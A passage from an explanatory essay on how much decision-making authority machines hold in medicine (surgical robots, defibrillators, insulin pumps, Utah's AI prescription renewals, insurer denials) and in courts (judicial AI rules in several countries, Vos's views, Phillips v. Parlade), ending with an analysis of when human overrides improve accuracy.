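Most robots in hospitals are at the bottom of this scale. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identifies 49 systems cleared between 2015 and 2023 and puts 42 at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. Its version of the scale starts at 1, so remotely controlled robots such as da Vinci are at level 1, whereas Yang and colleagues put them at 0. The three level 3 systems are the bone cutter, one that plans prostate biopsies and one that harvests hair follicles for transplants.

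A surgical robot that makes no decisions can still contribute to a patient's death. In 2015 Stephen Pettitt died in Newcastle after the first robot-assisted mitral valve repair in Britain. The surgeon had not completed his training on the robot. In 2018 the coroner found that Pettitt would probably have survived a conventional operation.

Researchers disagree about the upper levels. Lee and colleagues put bone milling at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) puts it at level 4. *Surgery 4.0* also puts laser eye surgery at level 4, because the lasers reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence after the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye. Its test is whether the machine or the surgeon's hand changes the tissue. But Yang and colleagues reserve level 4 for robots that make medical decisions. A laser that follows a surgeon's settings makes none, so by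 Yang and colleagues' wording it fits level 2.

The disagreement arises because the scale measures both how much a machine does and how much it chooses. The eye laser does almost all of the cutting but chooses almost nothing. Who decides depends less on the laser's level on the scale than on whether a person chose the goal and the plan beforehand.

The FDA treats all the robots it has cleared as moderate-risk devices and calls them "robotically-assisted", on the basis that the surgeon directly controls them. Lee and colleagues doubt that this still fits systems that plan and cut. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, although these included all three at level 3.

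Yang and colleagues also expect surgeons to lose manual skill as robots take over more of the cutting. Airline pilots have the same problem with hand flying. A surgeon who has milled hundreds of knees by robot and none by hand still has the formal right to stop the machine, but he may hesitate to do so if he would then have to finish the operation himself.

### Robots that operated on pigs

Bone is easier for a robot to operate on than soft tissue, because surgeons can clamp bone and it keeps its shape, while soft tissue stretches, bleeds and moves with the patient's breathing. In 2022 American researchers reported that their Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) had rejoined severed intestine in living pigs by keyhole surgery. STAR is at level 3 because it generated several plans, the operator chose one, and the robot then placed the stitches.

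The team operated on four animals. STAR's stitches were more evenly spaced and more consistent in depth than those of expert surgeons, according to the review *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. But in living animals the robot needed frequent corrections, because it placed only about 66 per cent of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, according to another review, *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*.

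Unlike STAR, which followed a plan, a newer robot learned by imitation. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. It succeeded on all eight without human help, but it performed only one phase of the operation, clipping and cutting the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body.

The training data came from people who operated the same kind of robot by remote control. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 18,000 of their demonstrations on 34 gallbladders, about 20 hours in total. The phase was divided into 17 tasks, such as grasping the gallbladder or placing the first clip. The operators also put the instruments in bad positions on purpose and recorded how to recover.

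The finished system has two parts. One processes the camera images and gives instructions in plain language, either for the next task or for a correction such as moving the left gripper closer. The other turns each instruction into movements. In one video on the project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the first part corrects it so that it clips only one.

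These corrections matter because errors accumulate over a long procedure. If a robot could not recover from mistakes and completed each of the 17 tasks 99 per cent of the time, it would finish the whole phase only 84 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁷).

The robot is hard to place on the scale. It did a single phase that people had set up, as at level 2, but it placed the clips and corrected its own errors without anyone approving a plan, which goes beyond level 3. The result is impressive as robotics but is little evidence of safety. A robot that failed in one operation out of four would succeed eight times in a row about 10 per cent of the time. In human patients, surgeons seriously injure the bile duct in only a few of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. To show that a robot did no worse, researchers would need roughly 1,000 operations without such an injury.

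The training conditions were also easier than an operation on a patient. People had already dissected the tissue to expose both tubes, and they excluded about 10 per cent of the specimens for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. Surgeons cannot exclude such patients, and unusual anatomy is one reason they injure the wrong duct.

By 2026 no robot of this kind seems to have operated on a patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, found no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in humans. According to *Robot-assisted spinal surgery*, a review from September 2026, most established spine robots hold a guide while the surgeon drills, and a robot that removes bone by itself has worked only on cadavers. The machines that cut patients' tissue by themselves, such as the bone cutter and the eye laser, follow a plan that a surgeon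 approved.

### Implanted defibrillators

Some treatment devices control when they act, and patients carry them for years. An implanted cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is placed under the skin of the chest, with a wire leading into the heart. Doctors implant one in people at high risk of a sudden, lethal heart rhythm. Gumbs and colleagues call the ICD "level 5 in all but name" because it senses, decides and acts without a clinician.

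That applies the scale loosely, because Yang and colleagues meant level 5 for a robot that performs entire operations, and an ICD makes only one narrow kind of decision. But the device does make the final decision about each shock. It measures the time between heartbeats, which is 300 milliseconds at 200 beats a minute. If the beats come faster than a set limit for long enough, the device checks whether the rhythm looks dangerous or has a harmless cause such as exercise. If it looks dangerous, the device may first try to restore a normal rhythm with a burst of rapid pacing, and if that fails it gives a shock.

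No doctor could take over the decision to give a shock. A patient whose heart stops pumping loses consciousness within seconds, and the chance of survival falls by up to 10 per cent with each minute the shock is delayed. The patient cannot consent at that moment, so consent to the implant has to cover every later shock.

Doctors still choose the limits, and their choice can greatly affect patients. In the MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming their devices. With the conventional settings, treatment began at 170 beats a minute after a delay of 2.5 seconds. In a second group, it began only at 200. Over an average of 1.4 years, about 20 per cent of patients with conventional settings received treatment they did not need, compared with about 4 per cent in the second group. Roughly half as many patients died in the second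 group, although deaths were few in both.

The doctors used the same hardware and changed only how readily it intervened. A needless shock is painful and may harm the heart, while failing to deliver a needed one can be fatal. A cardiologist who leaves the factory settings unchanged lets the manufacturer decide how to weigh those two errors.

### Automatic insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and need to replace it all day. In 2016 the FDA approved the first pump that adjusts part of the dose automatically. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes. A program estimates where the level is heading and adjusts the insulin to keep glucose within a target range.

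An automated insulin pump relies on a feedback loop like the one that holds an aircraft's altitude, but the pump's loop is harder to control. An autopilot that has raised the nose too far can lower it within seconds, whereas insulin from a pump takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and cannot be removed. Too much can leave the patient unconscious, so designers cap the doses and have the pump return to a preset rate if the sensor fails. In most systems the user still has to enter meals, because food raises blood sugar faster than the insulin can lower it.

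In a six-month American trial published in 2019, 168 people used either an automatic pump or a pump they adjusted themselves with the help of a glucose sensor. The automatic group's time in the target range rose from 61 to 71 per cent, while the others stayed at 59, a difference of about 2.6 hours a day. The automatic pump also made many of the small adjustments that patients used to make themselves, including those that woke them at night.

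On most insulin pumps, the doctor chooses settings for each patient, such as how much insulin they need for a given amount of carbohydrate. The iLet, a pump the FDA cleared in 2023, needs only the patient's weight to start and works out the doses from there. The doctor can raise or lower the glucose target but cannot adjust the dosing formula. This shifts more control over dosing from the doctor to the software, although the patient can still switch the pump off.

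### Prescription renewals in Utah

The FDA regulates devices such as the ICD but leaves regulation of medical practice to others. Yang and colleagues predicted in 2017 that machines at the upper levels of autonomy would fall under both kinds of regulation, and suggested that the medical profession might license a robot surgeon as it licenses people. Utah has faced a similar overlap with software that renews prescriptions.

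The company Doctronic developed the program, and Utah's trial of it began in January 2026. The trial covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, depression and high blood pressure, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The program can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The trial excludes high-risk drugs. The program verifies the patient's identity, checks for reasons the drug might be unsafe and sends uncertain cases to a clinician, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).

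Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy rules, according to the abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. The state did not license the company's software as a doctor. The state AI office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes renewals as routine work that follows guidelines.

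Doctors check the program's output for the first 250 patients, so the program was not yet autonomous in the sense used here when the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the program recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations.

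Out of 100 requests, then, the program would have renewed 72 prescriptions, and a doctor would have objected to six or seven of them. At the same rates, 10,000 requests would lead to about 650 such renewals, and once doctors stopped checking each case, nobody would see them before they reached the pharmacy. Doctors often disagree, so not all of these would be mistakes. The agreement figure could also be too high, since the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

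ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the AI office about the trial in April. The clinicians in charge of licensing say the programme blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026).

One dispute is whether the program should need access to a patient's health record before it renews a prescription. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined this question and compared the program with clinicians across the United States, who often renew prescriptions with limited information themselves. That comparison is fair, but it doesn't remove the risk. A common type of blood pressure drug can be dangerous for someone whose kidneys are failing, and early kidney disease may cause no symptoms.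 A patient could truthfully say that she felt well even though her record contained a blood test result that a doctor should review. If the program renewed the drug anyway, she would have no reason to seek a second opinion, as with a false all-clear in diagnosis.

### Insurers' refusals

Even when doctor and patient agree on a treatment, an American insurer may refuse to pay for it because it considers the treatment not medically necessary. The patient can still pay for it herself, but when an operation costs $50,000, a refusal often means she goes without it.

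Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care for lack of medical necessity. The reviewer must be competent in the clinical issues and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. Insurers may use AI, but the AI may not rely only on data about groups of patients. Software can approve requests without a doctor, because the law restricts only decisions that go against the patient.

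That asymmetry makes sense because a wrong refusal can damage the patient's health while saving the insurer money. A doctor has already judged the treatment suitable, so a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

The requirement may achieve little if the reviewer merely signs. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a program that matched diagnoses with approved tests. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, too little time to consider a patient's history. Cigna replied that the program dealt with routine, low-cost tests that patients had already received.

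An Arizona law that took effect in the summer of 2026 requires a medical director who refuses a claim to review it individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Regulators would still need to audit how these directors review claims to know whether they comply.

Pay can also push reviewers towards refusal. In January 2026 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to check requests for certain treatments. Only a clinician can refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so they profit when their reviewers say no.

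### Whether medicine has anything like landing in fog

A doctor whose plane had landed itself in near-zero visibility wondered how soon machines would handle the hardest diagnoses in the same way. In *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, the physician Arthur Lazarus (January 2026) objects to the comparison because a runway is fixed and its physics are predictable, whereas in medicine "the destination itself may be contested". He concludes that the human should never step aside entirely on the grounds that the machine sees better.

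The ICD is a clear counterexample to that conclusion. When the heart goes into a lethal rhythm, only the device has a usable reading of it, the treatment is known, and the patient has already agreed that she wants to survive. If a doctor had to approve the shock, it would usually come too late. Insulin pumps are a less clear counterexample because their users have time to think, but no doctor could review 288 readings a day for each patient. The bone-cutting robot is a weaker case for letting a machine act on its own, because it offers precision in work that a surgeon could do by hand.

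Lazarus also says that responsibility is clear when a plane lands itself, and that investigators can usually trace a failure to a known category. The 737 MAX crashes and the Überlingen collision were harder to classify, because their causes included software, staffing, manuals and training. He is more convincing when he asks who would answer for an AI system's mistake in medicine. Utah's promise not to enforce its conduct laws makes that question more pressing, even if patients can still sue.

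His point about the destination applies to choices about these devices. An ICD cannot detect whether a patient still wants to be saved. A man dying of cancer may not want repeated shocks in his last hours, but the device will still deliver them unless someone reprograms it. He can ask his doctor to turn off the shocks, and under the law of consent the doctor must respect that choice, even though the device would have kept him alive a little longer.

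## Courts: which rulings must be made by a judge

A court ruling settles what people owe each other or what the state may do to them, and the losing side cannot refuse it the way a patient can refuse treatment. If a judge finds that a tenant never paid the March rent and orders him to pay €900, he owes €900, even if he did pay and the landlord lost the record. He usually has a few weeks to appeal. Once the appeals end, the mistaken order still binds him, with narrow exceptions such as fraud.

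A court ruling can bind people even when it is mistaken. By contrast, if a doctor wrongly tells a healthy woman that she has a tumour, she is still healthy, and the next doctor is free to disagree. Courts let mistaken rulings stand because a dispute that anyone could reopen would never end, and the winner could never safely spend the money. Someone therefore needs the authority to make rulings that bind even if they are wrong, and legal systems generally give it to a human judge. The rules are less clear about the work that leads up to the ruling.

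### From transcript to ruling

| Task | What the software produces | How it can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | A written record of the hearing | It may drop a "not" |
| Research | Statutes and earlier cases | It may miss the decisive case or invent one |
| Summary | A short account of the file | It may leave out the fact one side relied on |
| Draft | The text of a judgment | The judge may adopt reasons she would not have reached herself |
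| Recommendation | A proposed outcome | The judge may follow it without forming her own view |
| Ruling | The binding order | It is the outcome |

A use higher in this table is not always safer than one lower down. A judge will notice a poor summary after reading the whole file, but cannot know what is missing after reading only the summary. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, fears this kind of influence more than "a dramatic coup by machine". In a lecture covered by The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*, she described a drift from standardised prompts and summaries to standardised risk scores and eventually standardised outcomes.

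Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon, would order the tasks differently. According to the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026), he finds the case for AI strongest where it gathers information, weaker where it analyses the material or proposes an outcome, and weakest where it formulates the judge's reasons. This order places drafting the reasons closer to the ruling than recommending an outcome. One argument for it is that a decision can seem right until the judge tries to justify it in writing. A judge who gets a recommendation still faces that test if she writes her own reasons, but she can skip it if the AI supplies them.

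It also matters when a judge uses AI. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, explained in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) how judges use it to anonymise judgments. The judge first writes the judgment in the normal way, the software then suggests changes, and the judge accepts or rejects them. Birss used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, and said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. A judge who asks for a draft before opening the file has no view of her own to compare it with, so she has to reason backwards from the text, like the pilots who received only a recommended airport.

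### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) addresses this question most directly in recital 61 of its preamble, under which AI may support judges but should not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain why legislators adopted a law and help courts interpret its articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in 1998 that they have no binding force of their own, so a litigant could not overturn a ruling merely because it conflicted with recital 61.

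A binding annex to the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. A recital excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that anonymises judgments. A tool that recommends outcomes is clearly high-risk. Tools that write summaries are harder to classify, because the Act also exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks that do not materially influence a decision, and a supplier could argue that its product only prepares the file.

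Courts may still use a tool classed as high-risk, but its supplier must manage risks and design the system so that people can oversee it, and the court must appoint competent overseers. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The Act does not outright forbid a state to automate small claims, and Article 22 of the GDPR would not stop a state that relied on the article's exception for automation authorised by law. A more serious obstacle is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives people the right to a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Its drafters had no reason to specify that the tribunal must be human. National constitutions can be stricter. Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to "the judges", which German lawyers generally take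 to mean people.

France has had a specific rule for courts since 1978. In its current form, no court may base a ruling that assesses a person's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. For most other significant decisions, French law forbids only those based solely on automated processing. The rule for courts lacks the word "solely", so on its plain wording a judge cannot base such a ruling on a personality score even alongside other reasons. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis*, by contrast, allowed a risk score as one factor among several. The French rule does not cover software that finds precedents or calculates compensation for a broken leg, because such software does not evaluate anyone's personality.

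### The English position statement

On 9 October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which describes its approach as "cautious but positive". AI tools must not determine the outcome of a case or replace the judge's reasoning, according to the legal news site Legal Cheek. A steering group must approve any new tool or trial. The judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable.

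*Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) lists the uses of AI that the courts have tried so far, including summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies and document analysis. Approved tools must keep their data in the UK and have no access to the web.

The statement is policy rather than legislation. It guides senior judges, the court service and the Ministry of Justice, while the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) is addressed to individual judges. A losing party who discovered a breach would probably still need an ordinary ground of appeal, such as an unfair hearing or inadequate reasons.

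The duty to verify is harder to meet for some tasks than others. A judge can check each entry in a chronology against the page it cites. To verify that a ten-page summary omits nothing important from a 2,000-page file, she would have to read much of the file, which the summary was meant to spare her. The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told peers that AI would be "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). That description fits anonymising a finished judgment but not choosing which facts a judge will read.

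### Rules in other countries

The United States has no single rule on AI for all its courts. New York's courts limit judges and staff to approved AI tools and hold them solely responsible for the result, according to the CADE Project's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*. LawNext's *ABA working group publishes guidelines for responsible AI use* (2025) describes national guidelines that warn judges about automation bias and urge particular caution in pretrial release decisions.

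In February 2026 a federal appeals court repeated a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026). The court was commenting on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI in his work on an election case, though it was not certain that this was the case under appeal.

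South African judges were still waiting for an AI policy in 2026 and had meanwhile set limits in individual cases. In *FJL v TGO*, Judge Ingrid Opperman distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as "a decision-maker or verifier of last instance", according to ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*. A judge can also give up control by asking one program to check another. In an earlier case, Judge Bezuidenhout suspected that lawyers had cited nonexistent cases, so the judge entered one of the citations into ChatGPT. The program's answer, that the case existed and was relevant, was wrong on both points.

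China uses AI in its courts far more widely, but its formal rule is similar. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told lower courts that AI must not replace judges in deciding cases, however advanced it becomes, and that its output is only for reference. The same year, the South China Morning Post reported that judges who rejected a recommendation from the courts' AI system had to explain why in writing. Such a requirement favours agreement with the AI, even though the judge formally makes the decision.

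Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the country's courts, adopted rules in 2025 that let judges use generative AI to help draft decisions if they review the text and take responsibility for it. The rules forbid tools that do not allow human review and software that infers emotions from biometric data. They also forbid basing a ruling on a prediction of reoffending drawn from personality or behaviour, so a Brazilian judge would have trouble using COMPAS the way the sentencing judge did in *Loomis*. In India, the High Court of Kerala told the state's trial courts in 2025 not to use AI to arrive at findings or decide what order to make.

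Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, makes the broadest claim. In a 2025 report to the General Assembly, she argued that people should have access to a human judge as part of their right to a fair trial, and warned that dependence on private suppliers could threaten judicial independence. Her report does not bind any state, though it interprets treaties that do. Those treaties predate any machine that could plausibly decide a case.

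### What courts do with the tools

Many court tools are near the top of the table. Scottish courts use AI for transcription, summaries and translation, according to LBC's *AI is ‘entering the courtroom to stay’*. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, 2026) separates core judicial work from court management and services to the public. A court can automate a good deal of its work without automating its rulings.

Frankfurt's local court has tried a tool that goes further. The city has Germany's largest airport, and the court receives more than 10,000 claims a year from air passengers. Under EU rules, a passenger who arrives at least three hours late is generally entitled to €250, €400 or €600, depending mainly on the flight distance, unless extraordinary circumstances such as a storm caused the delay. The claims raise the same few questions, and judges often write almost the same judgment.

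The tool, called Frauke, extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay from the documents the parties file. The judge decides whether the claim succeeds before Frauke suggests suitable passages from the court's earlier judgments, which she then selects and edits. Most of the effective authority should therefore stay with her. The main risk is that a standard paragraph about storms leaves out something unusual about the case, such as the fact that other airlines were flying.

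In Los Angeles, a program called Learned Hand appears to draft tentative rulings before the judge reviews them. Perfect for Roquefort Cheese's *gort-appointed attorney* (2026), a blog post and therefore a weak source, describes a test in which the program writes in the judge's own style and the judge must check the draft before issuing anything. A tentative ruling tells the parties how the judge is inclined to decide, so they can focus on the judge's doubts at the hearing. Under one procedure in California's court rules, it becomes the court's ruling if nobody asks for a hearing by the afternoon before. Where a court uses that procedure, a draft the judge only skimmed could bind the parties without a hearing.

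### Estonia's "robot judge"

Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it was not developing an AI to replace human judges in small claims or any other proceedings, though it wanted to automate procedural steps where it could. It was denying a 2019 report in the magazine Wired that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for disputes worth less than €7,000. Others repeated the story for years, often as if the machine were already in use.

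Germany's payment orders come closer to an automated ruling, and they are much older than today's AI. A creditor fills in a form, and a court computer can order the debtor to pay or object within two weeks. The court does not check whether the debtor owes the money. If he objects, which he can do without giving reasons, the dispute can go to a judge. If he does nothing, the creditor can obtain an enforcement order, which has the effect of a default judgment and becomes final after another two weeks.

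By the definition used here, the machine can make the final decision when a debtor doesn't respond, even though it doesn't weigh evidence or interpret the law. Few people object to this, presumably because most of the debts are real and debtors can get a judge by filing one short form. The process works worst for people who are ill, confused or afraid to open their post. They can lose a case they would have won, without any official having looked at the claim.

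### Arbitration and consent

People can also agree to settle a dispute outside the courts, through arbitration. They choose a private decision-maker and accept the result, called an award, as binding. Courts in most countries will enforce an award, usually without reconsidering whether it was right.

In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone and fall below a certain value. According to Legal Futures' *Vos*, the software evaluates the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator then reviews its reasoning. The human therefore makes the final decision, which also avoids a legal difficulty in countries that accept only people as arbitrators. French law, for example, requires a natural person in domestic arbitration. But the reviewer starts from a finished draft, so their contribution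 depends on how long they spend with the documents.

Construction disputes are a sensible place to begin because both sides are usually businesses with lawyers, and having no witnesses avoids the part of fact-finding that Paar considers least suitable for machines. A consumer who accepts an arbitration clause while ordering a telephone is in a weaker position, because she probably hasn't read it and could not have changed it. Recital 61 of the EU AI Act treats AI in alternative dispute resolution as high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties, so their consent would not exempt such a system from the Act.

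The online marketplace eBay decides 60 million disputes between buyers and sellers a year, 90 per cent of them without human intervention, according to figures quoted in Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026). A company's decision on a refund isn't a court ruling, and a dissatisfied buyer can generally still sue the seller.

### Vos's position

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who quoted the eBay figures, headed the civil courts of England and Wales as Master of the Rolls until he retired in autumn 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) predicts that programs will be able to decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges. Few serving judges have gone as far in public. He expects courts to use the programs at first only when both parties agree, and he expects that agreement to become automatic once people see how much faster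 and cheaper the programs are.

His main example is compensation for personal injury. He argues that working out the amount is largely mechanical once a program has access to every relevant recent ruling. In a 2026 lecture in Australia, he added the valuation of shares in shareholder disputes. Some existing law supports his view. For minor whiplash injuries from road accidents, English regulations set fixed amounts according to how long the symptoms last, and the original 2021 table ran from £240 to £4,215. Anyone can read the figure off the table, so the parties are more likely to disagree about whether the claimant's neck really hurt for 14 months, for example, which the table cannot settle.

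Vos says people should give up a human decision only "with their eyes open", with fully informed consent and after Parliament has changed the law following a careful debate. He thinks legal principles may prevent courts from imposing a machine's ruling on someone who objects. In his view, judicial decisions differ from other official decisions because they are a person's last chance to assert their rights. The government may use AI to set the amount of a pension, but the pensioner must then be able to challenge it before a person.

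He gives five reasons why people will remain important to justice:

- Human judges will still be needed for final appeals about a person's basic legal rights.
- The law has to develop as society changes, and humans should guide that development.
- Machines decide quickly, but people need time and human help to understand and accept a decision.
- Justice depends on public confidence as much as on correct outcomes.
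- Modern life is complicated, and people will want lawyers to explain it.

Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, warns that machines may never fully reproduce human empathy and insight, and that they base their decisions on what was known at a given moment. If people eventually became unable to check those decisions, human thinking might stop shaping the law. He also notes that many more lawyers doubt than believe that a machine could be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that Article 6 requires.

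A lawyer could explain a machine's ruling to a client, so the need for explanation does not show that a person must make the ruling. Confidence depends on people's attitudes, and Vos himself thinks younger people are less hostile to machine decisions. His point about developing the law is stronger, but it also creates a problem for his plan. In 1932 the House of Lords reshaped the English and Scottish law of negligence in a £500 claim by a woman who said she had found a snail in her ginger beer. A program trained on earlier cases might well have dismissed the claim as routine, and a human judge would have seen it only if she had appealed.

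Consent to a machine decision is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Vos points out that a program might assess damages in a couple of minutes, while the wait for a judge might be two years. An injured man who cannot work may accept the program's decision because he needs the money this month. The insurer deals with thousands of claims and can run the same program on its old files. If it finds that the program awards 10 per cent too little for back injuries and 10 per cent too much for knee injuries, it can agree to a machine decision in back cases and insist on a judge in knee cases. Both parties would still have consented to every machine decision. A law could prevent this by making insurers accept or refuse machine decisions for all claims of a given type.

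Vos acknowledges the other weak point, the line between a machine that assists and one that decides. He told his Australian audience that a judge given 1,000 recommendations will end up approving them because of "economic and time pressures". If he is right, giving each judge more cases could lead to machine-made rulings without anyone's consent.

### Phillips v. Parlade

A lawsuit in Nevada involved a judge accused of leaving a whole decision to software. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer, was a party to a family case before a state judge, Mari Parlade. She denied five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules require. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips said he had included the heading, but not in capital letters. He concluded that software had searched for the capitals and that no human had checked the result. The inference is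 weak, since a hurried clerk could have made the same mistake.

Phillips sued Parlade in federal court, claiming that she had delegated all of her decision-making to AI. In *Order to Show Cause* (2025), a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the District of Nevada counted this as at least Phillips's tenth federal case alleging misconduct connected with the state courts, none of them successful.

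American judges have absolute immunity from being sued over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. They lose this immunity only if the act was not judicial or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Phillips argued that a ruling without human thought could not be a judicial act. On 12 August 2026 Judge Gloria Navarro rejected this argument and dismissed the case for good. Berman (2026) explains in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* that Navarro applied the usual test, whose factors include whether the act is a normal function of a judge and whether it concerned a case pending before the judge. Issuing a ruling in Phillips's case met both conditions.

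Navarro therefore decided that Phillips could not sue Parlade even if everything he alleged was true. She did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, whether a judge may delegate a ruling to AI, or whether such a ruling would survive an appeal. Berman sees no fact in the decision to support the allegation that Parlade used AI. Phillips could still appeal in the state courts or file a disciplinary complaint, as the law professor Eugene Volokh points out in Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. Other courts may disagree with Navarro, because a federal trial court's decisions do not bind them.

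Only formal authority matters under the immunity test. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court asked whose output determined the result. That question didn't need an answer in Navarro, because immunity exists to make losing parties appeal instead of suing the judge. But an appeal is an imperfect remedy, because it mainly tests whether the ruling was right. A party can rarely question a judge about how she reached a ruling, so a litigant who suspects that nobody read his file may never be able to prove it.

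### The judge as overseer of her own tool

The EU addresses this problem by requiring human oversight. Once the postponed duties apply, a court that uses a high-risk system must decide who will oversee it. *Judges-in-the-loop*, an article on the AI Act, examines the skills, motives and biases that judges would bring to this role. It concludes that the task is too big for them alone, even though the judge who uses the system seems the obvious choice because she already reviews each output and can reject it. The article proposes a different way of involving judges.

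Judges have difficulty spotting bias in a program's recommendations partly because each judge sees too few cases. Suppose a program recommends 10 per cent less compensation for women than for men with the same injuries, and awards also vary for ordinary reasons, with a standard deviation of 30 per cent. If a judge handles 15 women's claims and 15 men's in a year, the two averages will typically differ by about 11 per cent by chance, so she could not spot the bias even if she looked for it. If a court pooled 3,000 cases, half of them women's, the typical chance difference would be only about 1 per cent, and the bias would be clear.

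She is also checking a tool she relies on to get through her work. If she finds it makes too many mistakes, she has to go back to reading every file in full, with the same number of cases waiting. Legal training also does not cover how to test software. She can tell when a paragraph misstates the law, but she probably can't tell that an update last month made the program worse at reading handwritten documents.

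The work should be split between the judge, who can check the output in her own case, and a separate team that tests the tool across many cases and has the power to withdraw it. England's steering group could serve as this team if it has access to the results and enough technical staff. However, override records would also show how often each judge departs from the tool's output. If a court president or a ministry could use those figures to question individual judges, the judges might start agreeing with the tool to avoid trouble, as the Polish employment advisers did. The team should therefore report on the tool without naming judges.

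## Does a human final decision make outcomes more accurate?

A human final decision improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects the machine's wrong answers more often than she rejects its right ones. Rules that reserve the final decision for a person are often based on the assumption that she will catch the machine's mistakes.

### When an override helps

Suppose a machine answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer overrides 80 of its answers, correcting 30 errors and introducing 50, so accuracy falls from 90 to 88 per cent. As with the formula for predicting reoffending, overriding yes-or-no answers improves accuracy only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases (here, more than 40 of the 80).

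The machine is wrong in 10 per cent of all cases and in 37.5 per cent of those this reviewer overrides, so her overrides catch errors almost four times as often as random ones would. They still lower accuracy, because the other 62.5 per cent replace right answers. Improving on a more accurate machine is harder. If it were right in 990 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who corrected all ten errors would still lower accuracy if she also overrode 11 right answers. With more than two possible answers, she can also replace one wrong answer with another.

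Counting correct answers treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the 30 errors the doctor corrected were missed cancers, and the 50 the doctor introduced sent healthy people for a second scan, most patients would accept the fall in accuracy to 88 per cent. The threshold rule for acting on a forecast also applies to overrides.

### People, machines and both together

Until recently the main evidence came from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments, mostly with AI that did not generate text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a preprint on generative AI released in October 2026, covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. The table gives the average difference in performance, in standard deviations.

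| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with a person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
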